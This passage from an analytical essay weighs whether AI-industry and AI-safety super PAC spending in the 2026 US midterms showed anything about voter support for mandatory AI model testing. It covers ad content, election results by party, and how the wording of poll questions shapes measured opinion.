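Voters who saw the networks' ads often learned nothing about the networks' positions on AI, so a win for a candidate they backed does not show what voters thought about mandatory testing. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative group Bellingcat. Leading the Future's network praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's political movement, and praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's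 early ads did concern technology, but they promoted one Republican's work on children's online safety and another's support for export controls on AI chips, according to The Spokesman-Review.

The money may affect policy more by helping particular legislators than by changing voters' opinions. In October, Public First gave $3 million, on top of earlier donations, to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. Wiener, one of the best-known authors of AI safety laws, won a House seat in California and will be able to write federal legislation. Defending Our Values also spent almost $1 million supporting Celeste Maloy, the only Republican behind the SAFE AI Act, which would make government testing compulsory. The group may have chosen her because she already agreed with it, so the spending doesn't show that money changed her mind.

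### The verdict after the midterms

The day after the election, Hashim wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that industry super PACs had failed while safety super PACs "won big". He did not think AI had decided most votes.

The first part of his judgment holds up better than the second. The results of the general-election candidates whom Gage names, leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats, depended mostly on party:

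| Network | Its Democrats | Its Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 won, 0 lost | 0 won, 3 lost |
| Public First | 4 won, 0 lost | 1 won, 4 lost |

Guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 12 of the 13 candidates, compared with eight for guessing that candidates supported by Public First would win and those supported by Leading the Future would lose. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, which explains these results better than AI money does.

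The smaller groups' record has the same weakness. Gage credits Guardrails Alliance and another new group, Tomorrow Together, with defeating all 11 of their targets, but that total counts Ohio Senator Jon Husted twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten candidates were Republicans, in a very bad year for their party. The swing to the Democrats could explain all nine of those defeats, but not that of the tenth candidate, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez.

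Hashim's better argument is that a super PAC can influence Congress without changing many votes if legislators believe it will ruin anyone who opposes it. Leading the Future's defeats made that threat less credible, and he expected Congress to pass a bill with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models in early 2027. The bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Leading the Future had more than $20 million left and has said it will return in 2028.

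### Public opinion

Hashim and Irwin wrote before the election that voters "overwhelmingly want AI regulation". In NBC's exit poll, which Gage cites, 56% of respondents said AI and data centers were at least a major influence on their vote. A Council on Foreign Relations essay reports that 26% of voters feel positively about AI and 46% negatively.

These figures show that AI is unpopular and that many voters cared about it, but they don't measure support for a testing mandate. The exit poll combined AI with data centers, so it counted people who were angry about a data center being built nearby. Someone who dislikes AI may want a ban, job protection or rules for children's chatbots, and have no interest in testing models for biological weapons risks.

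Even a poll about testing can measure quite different opinions, depending on its wording. The questions below are illustrations, not items from a poll:

| Possible question | What a "yes" would support |
|---|---|
| Should the government require safety tests before companies release the most powerful AI models? | A compulsory test, with no stated power to stop a release |
| Should companies need the government's permission to release these models? | Pre-approval |
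| Should the government require tests even if Chinese companies could then release similar models first? | A compulsory test, despite a possible loss to China |
| Should the government require tests even if they made AI services more expensive? | A compulsory test, at a cost to the public |

If 70% of people said yes to the first question and 45% to the second, safety advocates and investors could each truthfully claim that a majority agreed with them. The third question is worded as if testing would make the United States lose its lead, which is one of the main points the two sides dispute. A question that described a test as preventing a biological attack would be equally slanted the other way.

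A pollster can measure the effect of wording by randomly assigning people in the same survey to different versions of a question. Comparing two separate polls is less reliable, because they may have reached different kinds of people or taken place before and after a major incident. The groups also need to be large. With 500 people answering each version and opinion close to evenly divided, a gap of less than about six percentage points could plausibly be due to chance.
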